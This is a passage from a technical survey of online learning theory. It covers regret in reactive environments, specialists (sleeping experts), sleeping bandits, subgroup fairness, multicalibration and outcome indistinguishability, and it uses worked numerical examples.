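An environment may also respond to the agent's earlier actions. An expert's record then shows how well it would have done against responses to the agent's actions, not against responses to the expert's own actions.

*How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment*, by de Farias and Megiddo, illustrates this with the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The opponent plays Tit-for-Tat, cooperating on the first round and then copying the agent's previous move. An agent that always defects earns 5 + 99 × 1 = 104 over 100 rounds. The opponent's recorded moves are one cooperation followed by 99 defections, and constant cooperation against those moves would have earned only 3. The agent therefore has no regret,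 although constant cooperation would have earned 300 because the opponent would have cooperated in every round.

Their Strategic Experts Algorithm follows each expert long enough for the rewards to reflect how the opponent responds. In phase i, it picks an expert at random with probability 1/i, and otherwise picks the expert with the highest average reward. The nth time it picks an expert, it follows that expert for n rounds. It then updates the expert's average, using only the rewards the agent received.

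Short phases favor defection against Tit-for-Tat, because defecting for a single round can earn 5, while cooperating after a defection earns 0. Over ten rounds, cooperating earns at least 0 + 9 × 3 = 27 and defecting earns at most 5 + 9 × 1 = 14, so the algorithm learns to cooperate as the phases lengthen.

De Farias and Megiddo prove that, in the long run, the agent earns on average at least as much as each expert did while the agent was following it. To show that the agent also earns as much as the best expert would have if followed from the start, they assume that the opponent is "flexible", meaning that an expert's average reward over a long stretch approaches a value that does not depend on what happened before. Tit-for-Tat meets this condition for constant cooperation and constant defection, but an opponent that defects forever after a single defection does not.

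Without flexibility, no algorithm can always match the best expert. In another of their examples, the agent and its opponent each choose heads or tails every round, and the agent wins if the choices differ. The opponent plays at random for 20 rounds and checks the agent's moves against a secret string. If they all match, it plays tails forever. Otherwise, it continues at random. An expert that happens to recommend the string and then heads wins every later round. An agent that doesn't know which expert this is has about a one-in-a-million chance of guessing the string and gets no second attempt.

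### Policy regret

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed a definition of regret for reactive environments. Let fₜ be the loss on round t, which may depend on all the agent's actions X₁, …, Xₜ so far. Both definitions start from the agent's expected total loss, but they subtract different benchmarks:

standard regret subtracts min, over actions y, of E[ sum of fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁, y) ]

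policy regret subtracts min, over actions y, of the sum of fₜ(y, …, y)

Standard regret compares the agent's loss with what it would have lost by playing y while the environment kept responding to its original actions. Arora and colleagues point out that an algorithm can keep standard regret low by increasing the losses of the alternatives. For example, if some action causes every action to lose 1 on the next round, repeating it gives almost no standard regret.

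Low policy regret is impossible in general. With two actions, the agent must take one of them first with probability at least 1/2. Suppose the adversary makes every later loss 1 if the agent started with that action, and 0 otherwise. Over 1,000 rounds, the agent's expected total loss is at least about 500, while always taking the other action would have given a total loss of zero. The agent's standard regret is zero, because both actions have the same loss on every round.

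An adversary can also target a particular algorithm without such a trap. Arora and colleagues describe an adversary that runs a copy of Exp3 and sets each action's loss to the copy's probability of taking it. Exp3's probabilities become equal, so with two actions Exp3 loses about 0.5 per round. If the agent had always taken the same action, the copy would have learned to avoid that action, and the agent's losses would have shrunk.

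The problem becomes manageable if the adversary remembers only the last m actions. Arora and colleagues divide the rounds into batches of length τ, take one action throughout each batch, and give an ordinary algorithm the batch's average loss. If the algorithm's standard regret over J rounds is at most R(J), then

policy regret ≤ τ × R(T/τ) + T × m/τ + τ

The middle term allows for the first m rounds of each batch, when the adversary may still be responding to the previous batch. If R(J) = √J and m = 1, a million rounds in batches of 100 give a bound of 20,100, compared with 1,000 for standard regret. Tit-for-Tat is an adversary with m = 1, so this method also learns to cooperate with it.

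The benchmark is the best constant action. *Complete Policy Regret Bounds for Tallying Bandits* (2022) shows that limiting the adversary's memory does not always make stronger benchmarks achievable.

### Changing transitions

Tian and colleagues' combination lock makes the best policy in hindsight too strong a benchmark even though the environment does not react from one episode to the next. A fixed secret string of H bits determines the correct actions. At each step, the agent sees a random label, 0 or 1, and the correct action is the next bit of the string if the label is 0 and the opposite bit if it is 1. Over K episodes, the worst-case regret of any algorithm is at least proportional to

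min(√(2^H × K), K)

With H = 10 and a million episodes, the formula gives about 32,000, or 0.03 per episode.

The exponential bound arises because the transitions change. If the transitions are fixed but unknown and an adversary changes only the rewards, the agent can achieve regret in hindsight that grows as √K, with a factor polynomial in H. Appel and Kosoy cite the exponential bound as a reason to measure regret against the maximin value instead.

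### Agnostic reinforcement learning

Large policy classes cause problems even without an adversary. In agnostic reinforcement learning, the environment is fixed but unknown, and the learner looks for a policy that does almost as well as the best one in a given class. The class may not contain an optimal policy for the environment.

Jia, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*, start from three simple methods. The learner can test every policy separately, learn the effect of every action in every state, or act at random and judge each policy by the episodes in which the random actions happened to match it. For some classes, nothing does much better than the best of these methods. To get within ε of the best policy, the learner then needs roughly

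min(A^H, number of policies, S × A) / ε²

episodes, where H is the number of steps, A the number of actions and S the number of states. With two actions, 30 steps, a million policies and a vast number of states, the cheapest method is to test every policy. For ε = 0.1, this takes about 100 million episodes, leaving out constants and logarithms.

Many classes are easier than this. One example is the class of policies that take action 1 in one particular state and action 0 everywhere else. There may be a million of them, but in an environment without chance, each one either always takes action 0 or takes action 1 once. At the last of 30 steps, they can together reach at most 31 different combinations of state and action. Jia and colleagues define the spanning capacity of a class as the largest number of combinations its policies can reach at any one step in any environment without chance.

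If the learner has a simulator in which it can try any action in any state, the spanning capacity C largely determines how many samples it needs. It needs at least about C/ε² samples, because the reward could be at any one of the C combinations. About H × C × ln(number of policies) / ε² samples are enough, because the learner can sample a tree of everything the policies might reach and use it to evaluate every policy. For the million policies in the example, this is about 1.3 million samples.

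Without a simulator, a small spanning capacity may not be enough. Jia and colleagues construct an environment with 2^(2H) combination locks and start each episode at a random one. With H = 30 steps per episode, there are about 10¹⁸ locks, so the learner almost never sees the same lock twice. A simulator would let it return to a lock and try again. Jia and colleagues also give an algorithm that needs no simulator if the policy class also has a small set of core policies, and every other policy behaves like one of them except in episodes that pass through a few states specific to that policy.

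*The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari, 2025) proves that deterministic learners can need exponentially many samples even with a full simulator and an environment that is easy to cover. In the paper's example, some fixed distribution over states gives every state at least half the probability that any policy in the class gives it, but the learner does not know this distribution. A learner that can start episodes from such a distribution but has no simulator can also need exponentially many samples.

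The problem becomes manageable when the learner has both kinds of access, so that it can return to states it has seen and also start from a distribution that covers the possible next states well. This result assumes that a small number of hidden states generate the observations and that each observation comes from only one of them. Krishnamurthy and colleagues use this access to build a "policy emulator", a small artificial environment in which every policy in the class has approximately the same value as in the real one. Like the partial models that keep only what a task requires, the emulator does not need to reproduce the full distribution of observations.

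Demonstrations do not remove the difficulty either. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers a learner that can consult an optimal policy outside its policy class. Even if some policy in the class is just as good, the learner may need about as many queries as the class's spanning capacity.

### The best expert and the best guarantee

If the environment's behavior does not depend on the agent's earlier actions, the best policy in hindsight is the stronger benchmark, provided that the experts include the policy that secures a true model's maximin value. The expert bound also holds when every model on the agent's list is false, whereas regret bounds for incomplete models guarantee nothing in that case. A forecaster can get this stronger guarantee if the number of experts is manageable.

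In a reactive environment, the guaranteed value can be the stronger benchmark. De Farias and Megiddo note that algorithms with low standard regret still earn at least the maximin value of the single-round game, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma this is only 1. Suppose the agent instead treats each block of ten rounds as one decision and has the model "after the first round of a block, the opponent copies my previous move". Cooperating throughout guarantees at least 27 per block, while an agent that always defects earns 10 in every block after the first, so its regret against this model grows by at least 17 per block. Using ten-round policies as experts would show the same advantage for cooperating, so the comparison also depends on what counts as a single decision.

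Policy regret sets an even higher standard, which may be unattainable. In the environment where a wrong first action causes a loss of 1 on every later round, any true model of the kind Appel and Kosoy use must allow that loss after every action, so it guarantees no smaller loss. The agent therefore has no regret against the model even after losing on every round but the first.

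## Experts that predict only on some rounds or only in part

Hedge and Bayesian mixtures need a forecast from every expert on every round. The copying rule makes no forecast on the free bits, and adding an arbitrary one made "toss and copy" lose to "mostly ones". In 1995, Avrim Blum studied experts that may abstain, using the example of a program that schedules meetings. He assumed that some experts never make a mistake and that at least one of these predicts on every round. In *Using and combining predictors that specialize* (1997), Freund, Schapire and colleagues dropped this assumption and called experts that may abstain specialists. A specialist is awake on the rounds when it makes a forecast and asleep on the others.

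The main application of specialists, which are experts that predict only on some rounds, is sorting news articles by topic. A specialist for the word "goalkeeper" could predict "sports" whenever the word appears and abstain otherwise. There may be 100,000 such specialists, but only those whose words appear in an article predict its topic. *Contribution of expert aggregation to temperature prediction part II* (2025) uses specialists for weather, and each one predicts only when it is expected to do well.

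### How to treat a sleeping expert

A specialist has no total loss over all rounds, so the learner compares itself with each specialist only on the rounds when that specialist is awake:

regret against i = sum, over rounds when i is awake, of (learner's loss − i's loss)

For logarithmic loss, the algorithm is a small change to Bayes's rule:

1. Before the first round, give each of the N specialists a weight of 1/N.
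2. On each round, rescale the weights of the awake specialists to add up to 1, and forecast the weighted average of their probabilities.
3. Multiply each awake specialist's original weight by p/q, where p is the probability it gave to the actual outcome and q is the probability the learner gave.
4. Leave the weights of the sleeping specialists unchanged.

The algorithm treats a sleeping specialist as if it had repeated the learner's own forecast. This sounds circular, but the equation has a simple solution. If the awake specialists have a total weight of A and an average forecast of a, the learner's forecast q must satisfy

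q = A × a + (1 − A) × q

so q = a. The sleeping specialists have no effect on the forecast, and Bayes's rule multiplies their weights by q/q = 1. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) calls this the "abstention trick" and credits it to Chernov and Vovk (2009), in *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice*.

The regret bound follows in two steps. The weights always add up to 1, so no specialist's weight can exceed 1:

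(1/N) × product, over rounds when i is awake, of p/q ≤ 1

Taking logarithms gives

regret against i ≤ ln N

This holds for every specialist at once and on every sequence. With 100,000 word specialists, the learner's total loss on the articles that contain a given word is at most 11.5 more than the loss of that word's specialist.

Chernov and Vovk prove a similar bound for every mixable loss. For squared error, the bound is half of ln N. They derive the algorithm from defensive forecasting. Each specialist has a corresponding gambler who bets on its forecasts at the learner's odds, and the specialist's weight is the gambler's capital. When a specialist is asleep, its gambler places no bet, so the gambler's capital stays the same.

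### The copied bits again

Suppose the learner has two experts with equal starting weights. The copying specialist is awake only on the copies and is certain that each one repeats the previous bit. The other expert is always awake and always gives 1 a probability of 0.5. On a free bit, only the second expert is awake, so the learner forecasts 0.5 and neither weight changes. On the copies, the forecasts improve quickly:

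| Copy | Weight of the copying specialist | Forecast for the correct bit |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Second | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Third | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Fourth | 0.89 | 0.94 |

After n copies, the product of these forecasts is 1/2 + 1/2^(n+1). It never falls below 1/2, so the learner's total loss on the copies never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69.

The second expert could instead be "mostly ones", which gives every bit a 95% chance of being 1. The hundred pairs favor "mostly ones" over "toss and copy" by seven trillion to one, but they favor the copying specialist over "mostly ones" by about 420 million to one. The specialist doesn't lose weight on the free bits, while "mostly ones" loses weight on every copy because it gives the correct bit a probability of at most 95%.

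Specialists also reduce the number of experts needed to combine several rules. With 20 rules about different bits, an ordinary mixture needs about a million versions of each original expert. The learner can instead give each rule a specialist and a copy of the original expert, both awake only on that rule's bits, and keep one more copy for the remaining bits, which makes 41 experts. Each rule adds at most ln 2 to the regret, so all 20 add at most about 14, the same as with the million versions.

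Freund and colleagues give a similar example, in which a learner predicts each bit from the previous five. If each expert is a table that lists a prediction for each of the 32 possible patterns, there are over four billion experts. The same task needs only 64 specialists, each of which is awake after one pattern and always predicts the same bit. Only two are awake at a time, and the bound is the same as with one expert for each table.

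### Specialists and incomplete models

A specialist corresponds to an incomplete model that applies only at certain times. Kosoy makes this connection for predicting the next observation, at least when there are finitely many possible observations.

For these models, the specialist bound gives a rate of learning. If one of N specialists is true, the bound and Pinsker's inequality together limit the expected sum of d² over its awake rounds to (ln N)/2, where d is the difference between its forecast and the learner's. With 100 specialists, the two forecasts differ by more than 0.1 on at most 230 of those rounds, on average. Unlike Kosoy's convergence theorem, this bound does not cover forecasts of the distant future.

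A rule such as "the next observation is odd" can apply on every round, but it only partly specifies the observation. If the possible observations are 0, 1, 2 and 3, an expert with this rule would still have to divide its probability between 1 and 3, and dividing it evenly would repeat the mistake of "toss and copy".

The abstention trick also works within a round. The odd-number expert can copy the learner's own split between 1 and 3. Suppose the expert has a weight of 0.5, and the other experts' combined forecast gives 0, 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4. The learner's forecast is then 0.15, 0.27, 0.05 and 0.53. The total for odd numbers rises from 0.6 to 0.8, while 3 remains twice as likely as 1. If every observation is odd, the weight argument from above gives

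sum of −ln(learner's probability of an odd number) ≤ ln(1 / starting weight)

Kusum's bound for the reflective predictor uses the same idea. When the learner has several such rules, each one copies a forecast that the others help determine, so finding a consistent forecast is a fixed-point problem, as in Kosoy's market.

### Predicting several labels at once

In ambiguous online learning, hypotheses of this kind need no probabilities. Each hypothesis h lists the labels it permits for every instance x. The learner names a set of labels α and then sees the actual label y. If h* is the true hypothesis, the prediction is correct when

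y ∈ α ⊆ h*(x)

A learner that predicts a set of labels makes an overconfidence mistake if the set leaves out the actual label, and an underconfidence mistake if it includes a label that h* rules out. The copying rule permits only the previous bit on a copy and both bits otherwise. A learner that knows the rule can predict exactly these sets and never make a mistake, even against a hostile opponent. Kosoy gives the example of predicting a car's motion. Physics and the car's design limit the motion, but the driver partly decides it. Another example is a Python file that begins with "2=". The next character must be a second equals sign, but many characters could come after that.

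Underconfidence mistakes can be hard to detect. Suppose each hypothesis permits both 0 and 1 at every instance except one, where it permits only 1. If an instance has always had the label 1 so far, the learner can't tell whether 0 is impossible there or just hasn't appeared.

One solution is to name both labels the first m times an instance appears, and then only 1 until that instance is labeled 0. The learner makes at most m underconfidence mistakes, all at the exceptional instance. It makes at most N/m overconfidence mistakes over N rounds, because each one requires a different instance that has already appeared m times. With N = 10,000 and m = 100, the total is at most 200 mistakes. If there are infinitely many such hypotheses, then by Kosoy's theorem no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than √N mistakes, which is 100 here.

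The three possible rates mentioned earlier arise in different cases:

- The number of mistakes can stay below a constant. This is always possible with a finite list of k hypotheses, where the limit is at most k − 1. For some lists of 1,000 hypotheses, the learner can make 999 mistakes, whereas ordinary hypotheses with one label per instance would allow at most 9.
- It can grow as √N, as in the example with one exceptional instance.
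- It can equal N. This happens if there are infinitely many instances and the hypotheses include every possible assignment of permitted labels, because earlier instances then give no information about a new one.

The same three rates occur in "apple tasting", where a learner must bite an apple to find out whether it is good. Kosoy shows how to translate any apple-tasting problem into an ambiguous one with the same best mistake bound.

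These results assume that one of the hypotheses is true. They don't guarantee that the learner will identify every permitted label, since an opponent can avoid some of them forever. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) uses specialists for a related problem. Each specialist names a single label when awake, and the learner combines the specialists' predictions into probabilities for the acceptable labels.

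### Actions that come and go

When the learner acts, some actions may be unavailable on some rounds. A shop can't sell an item that is out of stock, and a network can't send data through a device with a dead battery. In a sleeping bandit problem, the learner sees which actions are available on each round, takes one of them, and observes only that action's loss. *Online combinatorial optimization with stochastic decision sets and adversarial losses* (2026) points out that regret against the best fixed action is meaningless here, because that action may be unavailable on some rounds.

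Gaillard, Saha and Dan (2022) compare several alternatives in *One Arrow, Two Kills*. In their example, actions A, B and C always incur losses of 1, 2 and 3 respectively. A and B are available for the first 500 rounds, and B and C for the next 500. A learner takes A in the first 500 rounds and C in the next 500, although B would have incurred a smaller loss than C.

| Type of regret | Benchmark | Regret in the example |
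|---|---|---|
| Per-action | One action, on the rounds when it was available | 0 |
| Internal | One action, on the rounds when it was available and the learner took some particular other action | 500 |
| Ordering | The available action that comes first in the best fixed ranking | 500 |
| Policy | The best fixed rule for choosing from each set of available actions | 500 |

Per-action regret does not reveal the problem because the learner did 500 better than B in the first half and 500 worse in the second, and the two differences cancel. Internal regret is calculated separately for the rounds with C. The policy regret in this table differs from the quantity that Arora and colleagues defined for reactive environments.

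Low internal regret always implies low per-action regret, and it also implies low ordering regret if each action's losses come from a fixed distribution. Gaillard and colleagues give an efficient algorithm whose internal regret grows as √T, even when an adversary controls the losses and which actions are available. *Near-optimal Per-Action Regret Bounds for Sleeping Bandits* (2024) improves the bounds on per-action regret in the same setting.

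Keeping ordering regret low is much harder computationally, though it doesn't require too much data. If the learner sees the losses of all available actions, it can run exponential weights with one expert for each ranking. With ten actions there are 3.6 million rankings, and if losses are between 0 and 1, the regret over 10,000 rounds is at most about 275. But with 20 actions there are over 10¹⁸ rankings, far too many for the algorithm to list.

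When an adversary controls both losses and availability, there may be no efficient alternative. *Adversarial Online Learning with Changing Action Sets* (Emamjomeh-Zadeh, Wei and colleagues, 2020) cites a proof by Varun Kanade and Thomas Steinke that the task is at least as hard as learning DNF formulas, which are rules such as "(urgent and short) or (not urgent and from a manager)". *Dying Experts* (2019) calls finding an efficient algorithm for learning such formulas a long-standing open problem. Emamjomeh-Zadeh and colleagues get around the difficulty with a weaker guarantee, under which the learner's loss is at most a constant multiple of the best ranking's loss plus a small regret.

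Efficient algorithms exist if either the losses or the availability is random. For example, *Improved Sleeping Bandits with Stochastic Actions Sets and Adversarial Rewards* (2020) treats random availability with adversarial losses. Even per-action regret becomes hard to minimize efficiently when each action combines many parts, such as a route through a network whose links can fail. *Hardness of Online Sleeping Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2015) shows that an efficient algorithm for such problems could be used to learn DNF formulas efficiently.

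### Changing action sets in reinforcement learning

In tasks with several steps, it also matters when the agent finds out which actions are available. Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025), in *Sleeping Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that can go directly to its goal for a penalty of 2. It can also go to a halfway point without penalty, but the last step is available only some of the time, and each wait adds a penalty of 1. Suppose the last step is available 40% of the time. An agent that knows in advance when it will be available can keep its average penalty to 0.96. One that finds out only at the halfway point incurs 1.5 on average. A third never finds out, and incurs a penalty of 2 each time a safety controller blocks its attempt. Its average penalty on the halfway route would be 3, so it goes directly.

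If the agent sees all the available actions at the start of each episode, learning is about as easy as with a fixed set. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Tighter Regret Bounds for Contextual Action-Set Reinforcement Learning*, prove a bound over K episodes of

regret ≤ √(S × A × H³ × K × ln L)

leaving out constants and other logarithms. Here S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps per episode, and L the number of possible arrangements of available actions. An adversary may choose the arrangement for each episode. The benchmark is the best policy for that arrangement, so it can change every time.

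This is possible because each action's effects stay the same from one episode to the next, so the agent can learn them without modelling which actions will be available. In the hard version of the bandit problem, an adversary controls both the losses and which actions are available.

Learning can be much slower if the agent sees only the actions available at the current step, and availability depends on what was available and what the agent did at the previous step. Drago and colleagues prove that the regret over T decisions can then be at least proportional to √(T × 2^(A/2)), where A is the number of actions. With 40 actions, this is about 1,000 times √T. The set of available actions becomes part of the state, and 40 actions can form about a trillion sets. If availability is random and independent at each step, the regret grows at about the usual rate.

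### Accuracy for overlapping groups

Specialists can also help a learner make accurate predictions for particular groups of people. *Advancing subgroup fairness via sleeping experts* (Blum and Lykouris, 2019) considers decisions such as whether to approve a loan. Each group can propose its own prediction rules, and the learner turns each rule into a specialist that is awake only for members of that group. If a person belongs to several groups, the specialists of all those groups are awake.

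With N specialists and T(g) people in group g, the learner's expected number of errors on the group satisfies

regret against the group's best rule ≤ constant × √(T(g) × ln N)

Without its constant, the bound with 100 specialists is about 215 extra errors for a group of 10,000, or 2% of its members, and about 21 extra errors for a group of 100, or 21%. The bound compares the learner only with the rules on its list and does not require forecasts to be calibrated within each group.

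A lender faces the apple-tasting problem, because it sees whether someone repays only if it grants the loan. Blum and Lykouris adapt the method by having the learner test one randomly chosen applicant in each block. With a million applicants, this makes the bound ten times larger, so the bound is useful only for large groups. The bounds of their other two algorithms don't depend on the total number of applicants, but one grows exponentially with the number of groups and the other grows faster with the size of the group.

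The guarantee also depends on how groups measure errors. Suppose each group wants a low average of two rates: the share of its good borrowers that the lender rejects and the share of its bad borrowers that the lender accepts. Blum and Lykouris prove that, in some cases, no single rule can satisfy two overlapping groups.

For example, suppose 100 people belong to both groups and look identical to the lender, but only 50 of them would repay. The first group also contains 950 people who are clearly good borrowers, and the second contains 950 who are clearly bad. If the lender rejects the 100 shared members, it rejects 50 of the first group's 1,000 good borrowers and accepts none of its bad ones, so that group's average error rate is 2.5%. But it also rejects all 50 good borrowers in the second group, whose average is then 50%. Accepting the shared members reverses these figures, and accepting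 them at random leaves at least one group with an average above 26%. If each group were judged by its number of errors instead, either decision would cause 50 errors in each group, and there would be no conflict.

The regret bound means no large group could do much better by leaving and using its own rules. A group may still gain by hiding some of its rules from the learner, as Blum and Lykouris show for a standard specialist algorithm. Running a separate learner for every combination of group memberships removes this incentive, but 20 groups can require about a million learners.

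## Multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability

Blum and Lykouris's guarantee limits how far a learner falls behind the best rule for each group, but the learner's predictions may still be too high or too low for that group on average. Multicalibration rules this out. It requires only that the predictor pass every test in a chosen class, so no hypothesis has to be true, not even an incomplete one.

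### Calibration within groups

Forecasts are calibrated if each forecast value matches how often the event happens when that value is forecast. People can act on calibrated forecasts as if they were the true probabilities. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) gives the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella, where carrying it on a dry day incurs a loss of 0.1 and getting caught in the rain without it incurs a loss of 0.9. Someone who knew the true probability of rain would carry it whenever that probability was at least 0.1. The same rule is best for someone who has only a calibrated forecast, and their average loss is exactly what the forecasts imply.

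But calibration alone can miss obvious patterns. If half of a group will certainly repay a loan and the other half certainly won't, a prediction of 0.5 for everyone is calibrated, even if the lender could easily tell the two halves apart. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, therefore require calibration within every group in a collection C, whose groups may overlap:

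|average of p(i) − p\*(i), over members i of S with p(i) = v| ≤ α, for every group S in C and every value v

Here p(i) is the prediction for person i, p\*(i) is the true probability given the available information, and α is the tolerance. The definition ignores up to a fraction α of each group, because some combinations of group and value contain too few people to check.

A learner must be able to identify the groups in advance. In one of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' examples, a forecaster looks a year ahead and gives each of ten days an 80% chance of rain in city A and a 20% chance in city B. It then rains on eight of the days in A and two in B. The mayor of A might complain that the forecasts were worse for A's sunny days than for B's. But nobody could have identified those days beforehand, so multicalibration doesn't count this as an error.

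### Correcting a predictor step by step

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give a simple algorithm:

1. Predict 0.5 for everyone.
2. Divide the predictions into narrow bands. Look for a group and a band where the average prediction is off by more than the tolerance, skipping combinations with too few people.
3. Shift the predictions for those people by the error, keeping them between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every remaining error is within the tolerance, then replace each prediction with the average for its band.

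For example, suppose 1,000 people apply for loans. 80% of the 400 homeowners would repay, and 30% of the other 600 would. The groups are everyone, homeowners, and the 100 self-employed homeowners, of whom 60% would repay. The tolerance is 0.05. The initial prediction of 0.5 matches the repayment rate of the whole population but not that of the homeowners.

| Group and current prediction | People | True average | Fall in squared error |
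|---|---|---|---|
| Homeowners at 0.5 | 400 | 0.80 | 36 |
| Everyone at 0.5 | 600 | 0.30 | 24 |
| Self-employed homeowners at 0.8 | 100 | 0.60 | 4 |
| Homeowners at 0.8 | 300 | 0.87 | 1.3 |

Each correction changes the prediction to the true average. The third lowers the predictions for the self-employed. This shows that 0.8 was too low for the other homeowners, so a fourth correction is needed.

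Corrections can undo one another's work in this way, but the process can't go on forever, because each one reduces the total squared distance between the predictions and the true probabilities. If the average for m people is too low by δ, raising their predictions by δ reduces this total by

2δ × sum of (p\* − p) − m × δ² = 2δ × mδ − m × δ² = m × δ²

For the first correction, this is 400 × 0.3² = 36. Keeping the predictions between 0 and 1 can only reduce the total more. For N people, the total starts at N/4 or less, since a prediction of 0.5 is off by at most 0.5. If every correction involves at least 1% of the population and an error above 0.1, each one removes at least 0.0001 × N, so the algorithm makes at most 2,500 corrections. The number of groups doesn't affect this limit. In practice, the algorithm has to estimate the averages from a sample of outcomes, which raises the limit by a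 constant factor.

The algorithm can also start from an existing predictor instead of 0.5. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that this raises the average squared error only slightly, if at all, and that any large change to the predictions lowers it.

Searching for errors takes the most computation. With 100 yes-or-no attributes, there are about 63 million groups defined by the values of four of them. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that finding a multicalibrated predictor is about as hard as weak agnostic learning, in which a learner must do slightly better than chance whenever some rule in a class does noticeably better than chance. Researchers believe that no efficient algorithm for weak agnostic learning exists for many classes.

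### How much data multicalibration needs

One way to measure a group's overall error is to multiply the error at each predicted value by the share of the population it affects, then add up the results. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows that keeping this error below ε for every group takes about 1/ε³ samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, whereas ordinary calibration takes about 1/ε². For ε = 0.01, that is a million samples instead of 10,000. The original algorithm's guarantee, converted to the same measure, requires about 1/ε⁷ samples, or 10¹⁴.

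The lower bound comes from a population with roughly 1/ε types of people. There are few groups, but a predictor can be multicalibrated on them only if it is close to the true probability for most types. Estimating one probability to within ε takes about 1/ε² samples, so estimating all of them takes about 1/ε³. If the number of groups stays fixed as ε shrinks, 1/ε² samples are enough, because the learner can estimate a separate average for each combination of group memberships.

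The first algorithms to reach 1/ε³ produced randomized predictors, so two identical people could get different predictions. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) shows that randomization is unnecessary, but that simply fixing the random choices in advance can break calibration. Suppose half of the cases are of type A, which always has outcome 0, and half are of type B, which always has outcome 1. For type A, a predictor predicts 1/3 with probability 2/3 and predicts 2/3 otherwise, and it does the reverse for type B. It is perfectly calibrated, because a third of the cases with a prediction of 1/3 are of type B, and two-thirds of those with a prediction of 2/3 are. But if the choice between 1/3 and 2/3 is made only once for each type, the calibration error is at least 1/6. Noarov and Roth's method first estimates a range for each type's true probability,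 with narrower ranges for more common types. It then chooses predictions near that range before fixing the random choices.

A learner may have access to the groups only through an optimization routine that finds the best-fitting rule in a class. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) gives an algorithm for this case that needs about d/ε³ samples, where d measures the complexity of the class. The best earlier algorithm of this kind had an exponent of 7 on 1/ε.

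### Telling predictions from reality

A patient either survives for five years after a cancer diagnosis or doesn't, so no one can check a prediction of 70% by repeating the case. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, propose judging a predictor by whether its simulated outcomes look like real ones. A tester A receives a randomly chosen person i with either the real outcome or one drawn at random with the predicted probability, and answers 1 or 0. The predictor passes if, for every tester in a chosen class,

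|P(A answers 1, given the real outcome) − P(A answers 1, given the simulated outcome)| ≤ ε

Suppose 10% of patients are in a certain group and have a predicted survival probability of 0.7, but only 60% of them survive. A tester that outputs 1 for survivors with that group and prediction does so for 6% of real cases and 7% of simulated ones, a difference of 0.01. Tests like this connect outcome indistinguishability to multicalibration.

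Dwork and colleagues define four levels of access. A medical board reviewing the predictor could have any of them:

| Level | What the tester can use besides the person and the outcome | Sufficient size of predictor |
|---|---|---|
| No access | Nothing | s / ε² |
| Sample access | The prediction for that person | s / ε² |
| Oracle access | Predictions for anyone it asks about | s × q^(c/ε²) |
| Code access | The predictor's program | d^(2^(c/ε²)) |

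Here s is the size of the testers' programs (measured as circuits), q is the number of predictions a tester can request, d is the number of bits describing a person, and c is a constant. Sample access corresponds to multicalibration. With no access, the predictor only needs to be multiaccurate, meaning its average prediction is right in each group.

The predictor's size rises steeply with oracle access because the algorithm adds each successful tester to the predictor as a correction. If the tester requests q predictions, the corrected predictor contains about q copies of the previous one. The squared-error argument allows about 1/ε² corrections, so with ε = 0.1 and q = 2, the size could grow by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

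Some growth of this kind is unavoidable if certain problems are hard. Suppose each "person" is a network of n points, and the outcome depends on how many sets of k points are all connected to one another. A tester can check this count quickly by querying the predictor about sets of k − 1 points in n smaller networks. A chain of these fast testers can force the predictor to solve the problem for large k. Dwork and colleagues' proof assumes that solving it takes time that grows as n to a power proportional to k. They argue that auditors of risk predictions used in courts should be able to query the algorithm, because some powerful tests can't be run on past predictions alone.

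Testers with code access can be larger than the predictor they test, since they have to read its program. *Supersimulators* (2025) restates this as a general result about simulations that fool testers larger than themselves.

### One predictor for many decisions

A hospital might use the same prediction of heart disease to recommend either aspirin or an invasive procedure, and a mistake has very different consequences in each case. A classifier trained for one decision may be little use for the other. Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021), in *Omnipredictors*, therefore look for a single predictor, which they call an omnipredictor, that works for many loss functions. For each loss function, a fixed formula turns the predictions into actions, and these must do nearly as well on that loss as the best rule in a class C.

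Gopalan and colleagues prove that a predictor that is multicalibrated with respect to C is an omnipredictor for all convex losses with limited steepness. To see why, we can compare the predictor with a rival rule from C on just the people with a prediction of v. The rival recommends an action, expressed as a number, for each of them. Under Gopalan and colleagues' definition of multicalibration, these recommendations are uncorrelated with the outcomes, so the average recommendation is the same for people with outcome 1 as for people with outcome 0. With a convex loss, giving everyone this average action can't increase the total loss. But the formula already picks the best single action for a probability of v, so the rival can't do better.

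The argument can fail for other losses. Suppose half of the people have outcome 1, and the rival recommends 0.5 for all of them. For the other half, who have outcome 0, it recommends 0 and 1 equally often. Predicting 0.5 for everyone passes the test, because the average recommendation is 0.5 in both halves. Let the loss be |action − 0.5| for outcome 1 and 0.5 − |action − 0.5| for outcome 0. The rival has no loss, while taking any single action for everyone gives an average loss of 0.25.

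Better tests fix this problem. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) describes a theorem that covers non-convex losses and requires only calibration and multiaccuracy. In Noarov and Roth's version, the multiaccuracy tests use the difference between a rule's loss if the outcome is 1 and its loss if the outcome is 0. In the example, this difference is −0.5 for everyone with outcome 1 and 0.5 for everyone else, so predicting 0.5 for everyone fails the test. Noarov and Roth show that about 1/ε² samples are enough for omniprediction, fewer than multicalibration needs.

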